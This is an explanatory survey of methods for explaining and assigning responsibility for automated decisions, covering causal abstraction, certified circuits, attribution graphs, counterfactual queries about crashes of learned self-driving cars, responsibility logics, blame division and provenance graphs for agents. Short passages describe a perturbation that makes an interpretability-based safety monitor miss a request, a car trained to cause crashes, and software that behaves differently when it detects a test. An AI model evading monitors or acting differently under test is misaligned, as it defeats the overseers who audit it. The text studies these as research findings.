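When a graph represents another model, whether it is faithful to that model is a separate question. Neural networks are a special case because *Interpreting Neural Networks as Gradual Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) establishes a formal correspondence in which each neuron becomes an argument and each connection becomes an attack or a support, depending on the sign of its weight. Yin and colleagues used this translation for their COMPAS network. The translation preserves the network's calculation, but the graph is as large as the network,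 and each hidden neuron is an "argument" that no one has put into words.

The SpArX method makes such graphs smaller by merging neurons that behave alike, so the graph becomes an approximation. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, measure the error in two ways. Input-output unfaithfulness is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs of the original and merged networks. Structural unfaithfulness is the same sum for each original neuron and the merged neuron that replaces it.

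Kim and Lee merge one layer at a time and recalculate the activations before merging the next, so that later layers can compensate for earlier errors. This reduced the input-output error from 0.0131 to 0.0104 and the structural error from 0.434 to 0.408 for a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons on a breast cancer dataset. A patient still cannot tell from these errors whether the argument shown for their own diagnosis played the role the graph gives it.

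Checking the outputs is also not enough. The job-first and citizenship-first loan programs give identical decisions, so a graph fitted to the decisions of one would match those of the other perfectly. A could wrongly conclude from the graph that citizenship was weighed in a run where the program never checked it.

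## Identifying steps inside a neural network

The bank's program has separate tests for job, salary and citizenship, so A could ask which one led to the refusal. If the bank replaces the program with a neural network, an engineer can record the value of every neuron during A's run, but the record is a list of numbers, none labelled "salary too low". Anyone who claims that the network took a particular step has to say which neurons performed it and what their values represented, and also needs a test that the claim could fail.

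### Swapping values between two runs

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of such claims. An algorithm with a few named variables describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network L and the algorithm H as structural causal models. For every permitted intervention i on the network, they require:

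τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Here τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone does not determine where in the network each variable is represented. A stricter version therefore assigns the variables to non-overlapping groups of neurons, one group per variable.

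The usual test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input and records the values of some neurons, then runs it on another input while holding those neurons at the recorded values.

Take an algorithm that first works out whether an applicant has both a high salary and citizenship, and then lends to anyone who has either this pair or a permanent job. Here are two small networks that both compute the bank's function:

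- The pairing network has one hidden neuron for the job and another that computes ReLU(salary + citizenship − 1), which is 1 only if the applicant has both. It lends if either neuron is above zero.
- The citizenship network has hidden neurons for the job, for citizenship and for "would qualify as a citizen", which is 1 if the applicant has a job or a high salary. Its last stage uses the "would qualify" value for citizens and the job value for everyone else.

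Suppose we run each network on A but take some values from a jobless citizen with a high salary. In the algorithm, the pair becomes true, so the prediction is a loan. The pairing network also predicts a loan when we swap in the value of its second neuron. In the citizenship network it isn't obvious which neurons to swap, so the table includes several choices. For the table's second row, we run the networks on a non-citizen with a permanent job and a low salary, and take the values from a jobless citizen with a low salary.

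| Run on | Algorithm predicts | Pairing network | Citizenship network, citizenship swapped | "Would qualify" swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | grant | grant | refuse | refuse | grant |
| applicant with only a job | grant | grant | grant | grant | refuse |

No choice of neurons in the citizenship network passes both rows, and swapping the job neuron as well doesn't change this. The algorithm therefore describes the pairing network but not the citizenship network, even though both networks make the same decision about every applicant.

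Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and other researchers trained one to determine whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers found nothing in the network that corresponded to the results for each pair when they examined groups of neurons, but they did when they rotated the space of a hidden layer's values so that each variable corresponded to a combination of neurons. In large models, the match between algorithm and network is usually imperfect too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate abstraction, which researchers measure by the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

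### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can also start from a network's components and work out later what they compute. A circuit is a subset of these components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. They test the claim by patching, which means fixing all the other components at some value, such as zero or their average, and checking whether the output stays nearly the same.

Researchers normally run such tests on a sample of inputs, and a circuit that passes may fail on an input that differs only slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with two guarantees:

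- Input robustness: for every input in a region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the whole network's output, while the other components keep fixed values.
- Patching robustness: for a given input, the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's output even if the other components take any values that inputs from a region could produce.

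To check either guarantee, the method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. A verifier, which serves the same purpose as the solvers used for sufficient reasons, then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

A circuit should also contain nothing superfluous, a requirement that can be defined in several ways. Hadad and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a toy network that has two yes-or-no inputs and six components. Component v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, v₄ and v₅ both output "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true", and v₆ always outputs false. The network outputs true if an odd number of its components do, so its output always equals x₂.

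| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| subset-minimal | removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| cardinally minimal | no working circuit is smaller | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit still contains unnecessary components, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works by itself. The deletion algorithm for sufficient reasons never has this problem, but a search for circuits can, because enlarging a circuit may break it. Here, v₁ works alone, adding v₂ breaks it, and then adding v₃ makes it work again.

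Hadad and colleagues prove that enlarging a working circuit never breaks it if the circuit must have both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any values that different parts of the network can take separately can also occur together. Under these conditions, a single pass of deletion yields a subset-minimal circuit.

If enlarging a circuit never breaks it, working circuits and blocking sets also have a hitting-set duality, like the one between sufficient and contrastive reasons. A blocking set is a set of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. A smallest set that contains at least one component from every blocking set is a smallest working circuit. Finding only some of the blocking sets still gives a lower bound on the size of any working circuit. In some of the experiments, deletion produced a working circuit of exactly that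 size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

The experiments used image models from the standard benchmarks for verifiers. The components were neurons for the MNIST digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other datasets. The table compares the usual sampling method with the certified one on input robustness, averaged over 100 batches of images with one circuit per batch.

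| Data | Size of sampled circuit | Size of certified circuit | Robustness of sampled circuits | Seconds to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 |
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 |

The certified circuits are all robust by design, because the algorithm drops a component only if the verifier confirms that the circuit stays robust without it. Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, and a robust circuit needed at most about three more components. Certification took longer than sampling, which took less than half a second. For patching robustness, circuits from the two usual patching methods scored between 33% and 63%, and certifying a circuit for CIFAR-10 took an average of 90 minutes.

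These guarantees cover only small neighbourhoods of particular images. They also do not show what the circuit computes, since a certified list of 16 neurons does not give an algorithm that a person can follow.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness, that adding or replacing a few example images can change the circuit a search finds. They run the search on many random subsets of the examples and count how often each component is included. If the runs agree clearly enough, a theorem guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the decision about that component would stay the same under any change to a limited number of examples. The method drops components on which the runs don't clearly agree. It works with any search algorithm, and they applied it to image models and to GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The resulting circuits were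 up to 80% smaller and often more accurate on unfamiliar images. Stability alone is a weak guarantee, though, because a search that always returned the same wrong circuit would also be stable.

### Several accounts of one network

Hadad and colleagues' toy network has five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. All five reproduce the network's answers exactly, but they compute them differently.

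Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 interpretations across all the circuits. They also looked for two candidate algorithms in the network, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

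As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

A decision can have thousands of sufficient reasons too, but they can all be true together. Méloux and colleagues, however, count two algorithms with different intermediate steps as incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. If one algorithm combines salary with citizenship and the other doesn't, A still doesn't know how the network reached its decision.

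The loan function shows how a mapping can create a step that the network has not yet computed. Suppose a hidden layer merely copies the three facts about an applicant, and later layers compute the decision. We can treat the copied salary and citizenship as one group and translate it as "pair" if both are 1. If we swap the whole group between two applicants, the later layers receive the other applicant's salary and citizenship, so the output always matches the algorithm's. The pair variable therefore passes every interchange test at this layer, even though our translation combines the two facts before the network does.

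Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. If the mapping may be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task describes any network that solves it, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- every hidden layer preserves all the information about the input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
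- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

The theorem does not apply to the citizenship network above because its hidden layer no longer records the salary of an applicant with a job. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models nearly meet the theorem's conditions.

They also tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice. The task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the algorithm had a single intermediate variable for the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched randomly initialised language models on 100% of swaps, even though these models had learned nothing and could not do the task. A perfect score can therefore reflect the flexibility of the mapping rather than how the model works.

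### Which mappings to allow

The most common reply is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues' own results give this some support. In a model with 410 million parameters, the score of linear mappings rose roughly along with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also partly learn the task.

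The restriction to linear mappings also assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that do not, but when they wrote, nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a large pretrained language model. An expert who presents a step found with linear mappings should disclose this assumption, just as an expert on actual causes should disclose the choice of variables.

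A better safeguard, in my view of the evidence, would be prediction on new cases.

When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy fell sharply. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits, but deny that every such algorithm explains much. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. Likewise, a description of the bank's network fitted to last year's applicants should predict the effects of swaps for this year's applicants.

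Méloux and colleagues also consider not requiring a single explanation. Someone who wants to stop a network from using citizenship can use any description that correctly predicts the effect of the repair. But A wants to know what happened in one run, and this doesn't help if two descriptions that fit equally well disagree about it. Approximate descriptions have a similar drawback for individuals, because even if 95% of swaps have the predicted effect, the ones that involve A may be among the other 5%.

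### Attribution graphs and the models that guarantees reach

Individual neurons in large language models tend to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train replacement networks that approximate part of a model using features that are easier to label. Only a few of these features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's internal state at one layer, and a transcoder approximates one of the blocks that update that state. An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, how these features influence one another and the model's next word. The graph traces the model with the replacements in place, so how accurately it describes the original model depends on how closely the replacements approximate it.

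Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how good the imitation is. Their results concern the accuracy and stability of explanations, not their uniqueness. They replaced words in sentences with synonyms, recorded the range of resulting internal states, and searched that range for the state that most changed the 20 strongest features. They then compared the lists of strongest features before and after the change. With one-word replacements, the share of combined distinct features that appeared on both lists was, in the worst layer, 27% for GPT-2's autoencoder and 62% for that of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model.

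In the main example, a request about how to "culture a sample" activates features for cell biology and mould, and the search finds a nearby state in which these features drop out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on them would miss the request. However, the search can choose any state within the range, and an actual sentence may not produce the one it finds. The models themselves are also unstable, as replacing one word changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time.

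Ladner and Althoff then use a verifier to compute an upper limit on the difference between each replacement network and the part it imitates, and they prove that this limit holds for every state in the range. The limits grow in later layers, but so do the largest differences they find with attacks, so cautious estimates don't fully explain the growth. Taking the verifier's limits into account when training an autoencoder cut the limit for one GPT-2 layer by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20.

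*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) obtains stronger guarantees by rebuilding the model, though the proofs apply only to the rebuilt model and not to the original. Somani changed a network the size of GPT-2 to make it easier to verify and replaced some of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, with short programs. A solver then proved that a circuit with three connections chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that each connection matters for some prompt. For the closely related task of closing brackets, the only exact circuit that Somani extracted kept all 144 attention heads. In a smaller model, ordinary retraining restored the right answers by bypassing the installed program, so a model may contain a readable component without relying on it.

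*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that methods for proving properties of circuits still work only on small models, and that they certify a circuit's behaviour without showing that the circuit is the only correct one. Ladner and Althoff test models up to the size of Gemma 2 2B (2.6 billion parameters), where they certify autoencoders one layer at a time. They have not managed to link the layers into a proof about a whole model, even for GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Attribution graphs can cover much larger models, but without a proven limit on how far the replacement model departs from the original.

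## Purpose, knowledge and blame

Courts usually treat deliberate harm more severely than an accident, so they need to know why an agent acted as well as what it did. Even a complete list of the steps inside a program or neural network may not show why it acted. One formal approach is to look for a program's purpose in how it would have behaved in other circumstances. Another is to build a logic with operators for agency, knowledge, intention and obligation.

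### Three cars and one crash

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, take the first approach to a crash at an intersection. A self-driving car sees another car with its right turn signal on. The self-driving car enters the intersection without having the right of way, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. The self-driving car is at fault, but the penalty for its owner may depend on which kind of car it is:

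- The standard car drives carefully but relies on the turn signal, as human drivers often do.
- The impatient car is indifferent to the risk of a crash.
- The pathological car takes any opportunity to crash that doesn't require an obvious traffic offence, perhaps as part of an insurance fraud.

All three cars do the same thing in this crash. To tell them apart, an investigator can ask about two situations that did not occur. The first question is whether a different turn signal could have led the car to stay where it was. The second is whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn. A car that would have waited may be luring the other one into its path.

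| Car | Signal question | Waiting question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | no |
| Impatient | no | no |
| Pathological | no | yes |

If the answer to the signal question is yes, the investigator can stop. Otherwise, the waiting question distinguishes the impatient car from the pathological one.

### From a log to an answer

Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid that answers such questions in four steps:

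1. The investigator picks the critical moment in the car's log, and the recorded inputs become equations, such as "the other car's position is 1.376" and "the other car's signal is right".
2. The investigator replaces some of these values or lets them vary, for example by allowing any position from 1.0 to 1.5. The tool excludes the case that actually occurred.
3. Symbolic execution runs the program with symbols in place of the open values. At each test in the code, a solver works out which results are possible. If both are, the run splits in two. Each path produces a formula that gives the conditions for taking it and the decision at the end. Joining these formulas with "or" describes everything the program can do in the chosen cases.
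4. An SMT solver uses the combined formula to answer the question.

Suppose an investigator applies this to B and the job-first loan program, leaving citizenship open. B has no job and a high salary, so the first two tests each have only one possible outcome. The citizenship test has two, so the run splits into a path that ends in a loan and one that ends in refusal. Excluding B's actual case removes the refusal path, and the solver finds that B would have got the loan as a citizen.

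The tool accepts three kinds of question. A "did" question asks whether the program made a certain decision on the logged inputs. A "might" question asks whether it would make that decision in at least one of the chosen cases, and if so, the solver returns such a case. A "would" question asks whether it would make that decision in all of them, and if not, the solver returns a counterexample. A "yes" to a "would" question gives the same kind of guarantee as a sufficient reason, but the investigator chooses which inputs to fix, and that set need not be minimal.

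Questions about the final decision alone are function-level, so they would have the same answers for the job-first and citizenship-first programs. But soid also accepts questions about a program's internal variables, so an investigator can ask whether the bank's code tested citizenship if the code records that.

The soid tool holds the car's surroundings still after the critical moment. The investigator therefore does not have to model traffic, but soid can determine only whether the car would have moved, not whether it would have crashed.

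### What the three cars did

To test the method, Judson and colleagues trained three cars in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. They rewarded the standard car for speed and penalised it heavily for crashing. They rewarded the impatient car only for speed, and the pathological car mainly for crashes. The three cars ran the same C code with different learned decision models. The tool had access to the code and the logs, but not to the simulator.

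| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Seconds | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move? | yes | yes | yes | 4 | 1 |
| Might it have stayed, given another signal? | yes | no | no | 8 | 3 |
| The same, with an irrelevant third car nearby | yes | no | no | 16–17 | 3 |
| Might it have stayed, given any signal and a position from 1.0 to 1.5? | yes | no | yes | 139–280 | 19 |

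The answers distinguish the three cars, but the last question is broader than the waiting question it stands for. It lets both the signal and the position vary, so the standard car's "yes" follows from its answer to the signal question. The pathological car's "yes" is more informative because no signal would have made that car stay while the other car was in its actual position, so the "yes" must depend on a different position. The investigator still has to check whether the case the solver returned resembles a trap.

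"Would" and "might" versions of the same question took about equally long to answer, although proving that something holds in every case often takes much longer than finding one example. Judson and colleagues attribute the similar times to the small number of cases that each question covers. Questions that allowed a range of positions, expressed as decimal numbers, were roughly 20 to 35 times slower to answer, mostly because of symbolic execution. Judson and colleagues warn that this slowdown could seriously limit practical use.

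### A fault outside the model

The same tool can also examine unintended errors. Judson and colleagues trained a decision tree to classify people's health risk, partly from their body mass index (BMI). The surrounding program calculates BMI using the formula for kilograms and metres, but it receives pounds and inches. Someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall has a BMI of about 36, but the program would calculate 250/70², or about 0.05. In the test case, it classified a high-risk person as low-risk.

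The decision tree is correct, so an explanation of the tree alone would miss the problem. A sufficient reason might correctly include the very low BMI without revealing that the number is wrong. Judson and colleagues instead analyse the whole program, including the code that prepares the tree's inputs.

The tool took 0.8 seconds to confirm the low-risk result, and 4 seconds to find that some other weight would have led to a high-risk result. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues write in *soid* that these answers establish that the missing conversion contributed to the error. This seems too strong, because a different weight could also change the result of a program without the bug. The weight that the solver returns would be a better clue to the bug, because the program would calculate a BMI of 30 for the person in the example above only at a weight of 147,000 pounds.

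### Proving programs correct in advance

Judson and colleagues give two reasons for investigating a program's decisions after the fact, even though it would be ideal to prove the program safe before anyone uses it. Proofs about whole programs can require more resources than is practical, and for many decisions nobody agrees on what a correct program should do.

AI may reduce the expense of verification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change the economics of verification because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, even if the model that wrote it is unreliable. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) still found that language models struggled to complete proofs about systems software, even when people had stated the theorems formally and supplied the relevant libraries. In April, *PROMISE* (2026) judged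 such methods far from ready for large verification projects. Both papers describe the models of early 2026, and newer models may do better.

Making proofs easier to produce would not solve the second problem. Almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash with a memory error, but there is much less agreement on when a car may rely on another driver's turn signal. A proof also covers only the property someone wrote down, so the health-risk program could be proved memory-safe and still confuse pounds with kilograms.

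### Does the pattern show a purpose?

Judson and colleagues deliberately avoid asking whether a program can have intentions. They point out that a court can't replay a person's thoughts, so it asks whether the facts are consistent with purposeful behaviour. In their view, an investigator can judge a program the same way and then hold its owner or operator responsible. They compare the owner with an employer, who must train staff not to cause harm.

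The comparison supports using behaviour as evidence, but the same behaviour can have several explanations. An impatient car moves in every case tested, and so does a car with a bug that makes it ignore other vehicles. Two yes-or-no questions have only four possible pairs of answers, so they can distinguish at most four explanations. The experiment began with three known candidate explanations, but a real investigator may not know the candidates.

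A correct label doesn't settle blame either. Judson and colleagues note that an emergency might justify reckless driving if waiting would have caused greater harm than a minor crash. The best evidence of what the pathological car's maker wanted is probably the training reward for crashes, which the tool doesn't examine. Judson and colleagues leave open how a court should weigh a program's apparent purpose against documents showing that its owner intended something else.

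The investigator's choice of questions also matters. The pathological car's owner could ask only the signal question, which gives the same answer as for an impatient car, or choose a range of positions that leaves out the ones where the car lies in wait. Each answer would be true. The best protection is probably to let the other side ask its own questions, as in a cross-examination. If the owner claims that the car would always have moved, the victim's lawyer can widen the range and use the solver to search for an exception.

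All the answers also depend on soid's assumption that the log and the program are the ones from the crash. A manufacturer could hand over a harmless version of the software, or one that behaves differently when it detects a test.

The tool's most serious technical limit is the type of program it can analyse. It handles the crash car's small learned model, but Judson and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work. They suggest using neural-network verifiers, which have the scaling problems described in earlier sections. The tool also assumes that a program behaves the same way whenever it gets the same inputs, which rules out a language model that generates text partly at random. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) addresses agents that involve chance. It uses two numerical measures, agency and the intention quotient, to judge after a harm how far an agent's behaviour was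 intentional.

### Seeing to it that

The second approach defines what it would mean for an agent to have intentions, and how they affect responsibility, rather than inferring intentions from behaviour. It uses stit logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", which represents time as a branching tree. Several histories, or complete courses of events, pass through each moment. An agent's options divide these histories into groups, one for each option, and choosing an option rules out the histories in every other group. The agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every history that remains.

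*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) combines this idea with operators for knowledge, intention and obligation. In the table, α is an agent and φ is any statement.

| Formula | Reading | True if |
|---|---|---|
| [α]φ | α sees to it that φ | φ holds in every history that α's choice leaves open |
| ◇φ | φ was possible | φ holds in some history through this moment |
| K_α φ | α knows φ | φ holds in every situation that α can't distinguish from the actual one |
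| I_α φ | α intends φ | φ holds in every situation that fits one of α's intentions |
| ⊙_α φ | α ought to see to it that φ | all of α's best options bring about φ |

He defines three categories of responsibility for bringing something about:

- Causal: [α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ. The agent saw to it that φ and could have seen to it that φ did not happen.
- Informational: K_α[α]φ ∧ ◇K_α[α]¬φ. The agent did so knowingly and could have knowingly prevented φ.
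- Motivational: K_α[α]φ ∧ I_α[α]φ ∧ ◇K_α[α]¬φ. The agent also did so intentionally.

Suppose a loan officer can refuse B, approve B, or pass the file to a colleague who may do either. The officer presses a button that refuses B, believing that it only archives the file. The officer is causally but not informationally responsible for the refusal. An officer who knows what the button does, and knows how to approve the loan, is also informationally responsible. If that officer wants B to be refused, the officer is motivationally responsible too.

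Each category also has a passive form for omissions. If the officer passes the file to the colleague, who refuses B, the officer does not see to the refusal but could have prevented it by approving the loan. The formula for this passive causal responsibility is φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ.

Whether responsibility deserves blame depends on what the agent ought to have done. Ramírez Abarca distinguishes an objective obligation, which depends on the facts, from a subjective one, which depends on what the agent knows. Consider a doctor who gives a patient a drug. Blame is greatest if both the facts and the doctor's information required withholding it. It is lower if only the doctor's information did, so that giving the drug was an unjustified risk that turned out well. It is lower still if the drug was harmful but the doctor couldn't have known. Without either obligation, there is no blame. At each level, blame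 also increases from causal to informational to motivational responsibility.

### Where the definitions go wrong

These definitions can excuse people who plainly did something wrong. Suppose the loan officer can't approve loans, and can only refuse B or pass the file to the colleague. Neither option guarantees that B avoids a refusal. An officer who refuses B out of spite is therefore not responsible for the refusal in any of the three categories, even though passing on the file would have given B a chance. The same holds for a driver who deliberately hits another car when braking would probably, but not certainly, have prevented the crash. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that his conditions are lenient towards blameworthy agents, and says he chose them because they keep the relation between active and passive responsibility simple.

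The treatment of intention has the opposite fault. His axioms imply that if an agent intends one thing and knows that another must come with it, the agent intends both. By these axioms, an officer who wants to clear a backlog by this evening, and knows that the only way is to refuse B, intends to refuse B. Many people would call the refusal a foreseen side effect. The distinction matters if a law punishes only those who aimed at the harm.

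Even with better definitions, someone would have to supply the facts. The logic can express the claim that the pathological car intended to crash, but no log records the car's intentions, and an expert who wrote them into the model would be assuming the answer. Computation is also an obstacle, because Ramírez Abarca leaves open whether any program could always decide if a formula of the logic is satisfiable. He also hasn't shown that his proof system can derive every valid formula, though he proves this for a variant that scores objective and subjective obligations separately.

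The definitions are still useful for showing what evidence a claim requires. A prosecutor who says that a company knowingly caused a crash must show that the company's car caused it, and also that the company knew what it was bringing about and knew how to prevent it.

### Blame and what an agent knew

Knowledge can also be a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame that takes the agent's uncertainty into account. It starts from the situations the agent considered possible before acting, with a probability for each. Blame is the expected degree of responsibility across them:

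blame = sum over situations of (probability × degree of responsibility)

In one example, a firing squad has ten excellent marksmen. Only one of them has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. They all shoot, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each marksman believed there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

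The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities one uses. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that kills the patient. The doctor thought there was a 1% chance of this, but a doctor who had read the current guidelines would have put it at 50%. The degree of blame is 0.01 by the doctor's own beliefs and 0.5 by the beliefs the doctor should have had. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments may depend on what the doctor should have known. The definition works with either set of beliefs, so a court has to choose. If the court always used the agent's actual beliefs, a company could reduce its blame by not testing its product.

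*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the underlying degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out an agent's intentions and alternatives, though they accept that moral judgement needs both. A marksman who hopes his rifle is loaded therefore gets the same 1/10 as one who hopes it isn't.

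### Dividing blame between agents

Sometimes a group could have prevented a harm that none of its members could have prevented alone. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses fishermen who together exhaust their fishing ground. Together they could have guaranteed that there would be fish in future, so the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. The paper suggests that Chockler and Halpern's measures could help divide this blameworthiness among the fishermen, but leaves the details to further research.

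Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare five ways of dividing blame among agents that work together over time. The total loss is the difference between the best result the agents could have expected and the result their actual behaviour leads them to expect. For any group of agents, one can also calculate how much of the loss they could have avoided by doing their best while everyone else behaved as before. The methods use these amounts differently:

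- Marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could have saved alone.
- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than that group could have saved.
- The Shapley value averages what each agent adds to the savings over all orders, as it did for features.
- The Banzhaf index averages the same additions, but gives equal weight to every set of other agents.
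- Average participation takes each possible group and divides what it could have saved equally among its members, leaving out agents who never make a difference. It then averages over all groups.

In one experiment, four agents each choose between two actions at every step. They succeed if enough of them choose the second action, but all four always choose the first. The table shows the total blame under each definition when the loss is set to 1.

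| Method | One agent needed | Two needed | Three needed | All four needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

If one agent would have been enough for success, marginal contribution assigns total blame equal to four times the loss. If success required two or more agents, it assigns no blame, because no agent could have changed the result alone. The Banzhaf index can also assign too much blame. Only the Shapley value always distributes exactly the loss that occurred.

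An experiment with two agents steering one vehicle across a grid showed another problem with the Shapley value. One agent chose the moves, and the other could override them but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent performs best when it correctly predicts the first one's mistakes. But neither the Shapley value nor the Banzhaf index gave it the least blame when its prediction was correct, so it could have reduced its blame by predicting less accurately.

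Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. No method can have all four of these properties:

- The blame adds up to the loss.
- Agents who contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- An agent who makes no difference gets none.
- An agent never gets more blame for behaving in a way that improves the result, if the others behave as before.

The Shapley value has the first three, so it must lack the last. Average participation gave the overriding agent the least blame when its prediction was correct, but it can leave most of the loss unassigned, as the table shows. Whoever chooses a method must therefore decide whether accounting for the whole loss matters more than rewarding good performance. They also need a numerical measure of the result, which the parties to a real crash may dispute.

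An investigator may also not know exactly how each agent behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that this uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame beyond what full knowledge would justify, a safeguard inspired by William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their experiments, using a single best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically blamed an agent too much, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A cautious version of the Shapley value never blamed an agent too much, but the total blame it assigned fell as the uncertainty grew. This protects agents from unfounded accusations, but it also lets a company reduce its system's share of the blame by keeping poor records.

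## Records of what an AI agent did

A company that uses a language-model agent has little excuse for poor records. Such an agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a booking database, reads the result and chooses its next step until the task is finished. The tool calls, the results and any messages to customers or other agents pass through ordinary software, which can log them even if nobody understands the network inside the model.

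### Provenance graphs

A plain log lists events in order. A provenance graph also shows which steps used or produced which pieces of data. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the consortium that sets the rules of the web, builds such graphs from three kinds of node:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a message, a booking record or a policy.
- An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities.
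- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel reservation 59XX6W. The agent looks up the booking, compares it with the refund policy and proposes the cancellation. The customer answers "yes", and the agent cancels the booking. In the graph below, activities are in capitals, and each arrow points from a result to something that contributed to it.

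```
cancelled booking
└─ wasGeneratedBy → CANCEL
   ├─ wasAssociatedWith → AI agent ─ actedOnBehalfOf → airline
   ├─ used → reservation number ─ wasDerivedFrom → customer's request
   ├─ used → customer's "yes" ─ wasAttributedTo → customer
   └─ used → proposal to cancel
      └─ wasGeneratedBy → CHECK
         ├─ wasAssociatedWith → AI agent
         ├─ used → refund policy
         └─ used → booking record
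```

Each arrow stands for a statement, such as used(CANCEL, reservation number). W3C also specified the model in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists".

Software can log most of these arrows automatically, but the standard leaves it to whoever draws the graph to judge when one thing derives from another. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity used that paint and generated a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Likewise, the CHECK activity used the refund policy, but the log alone doesn't show that the policy affected the proposal.

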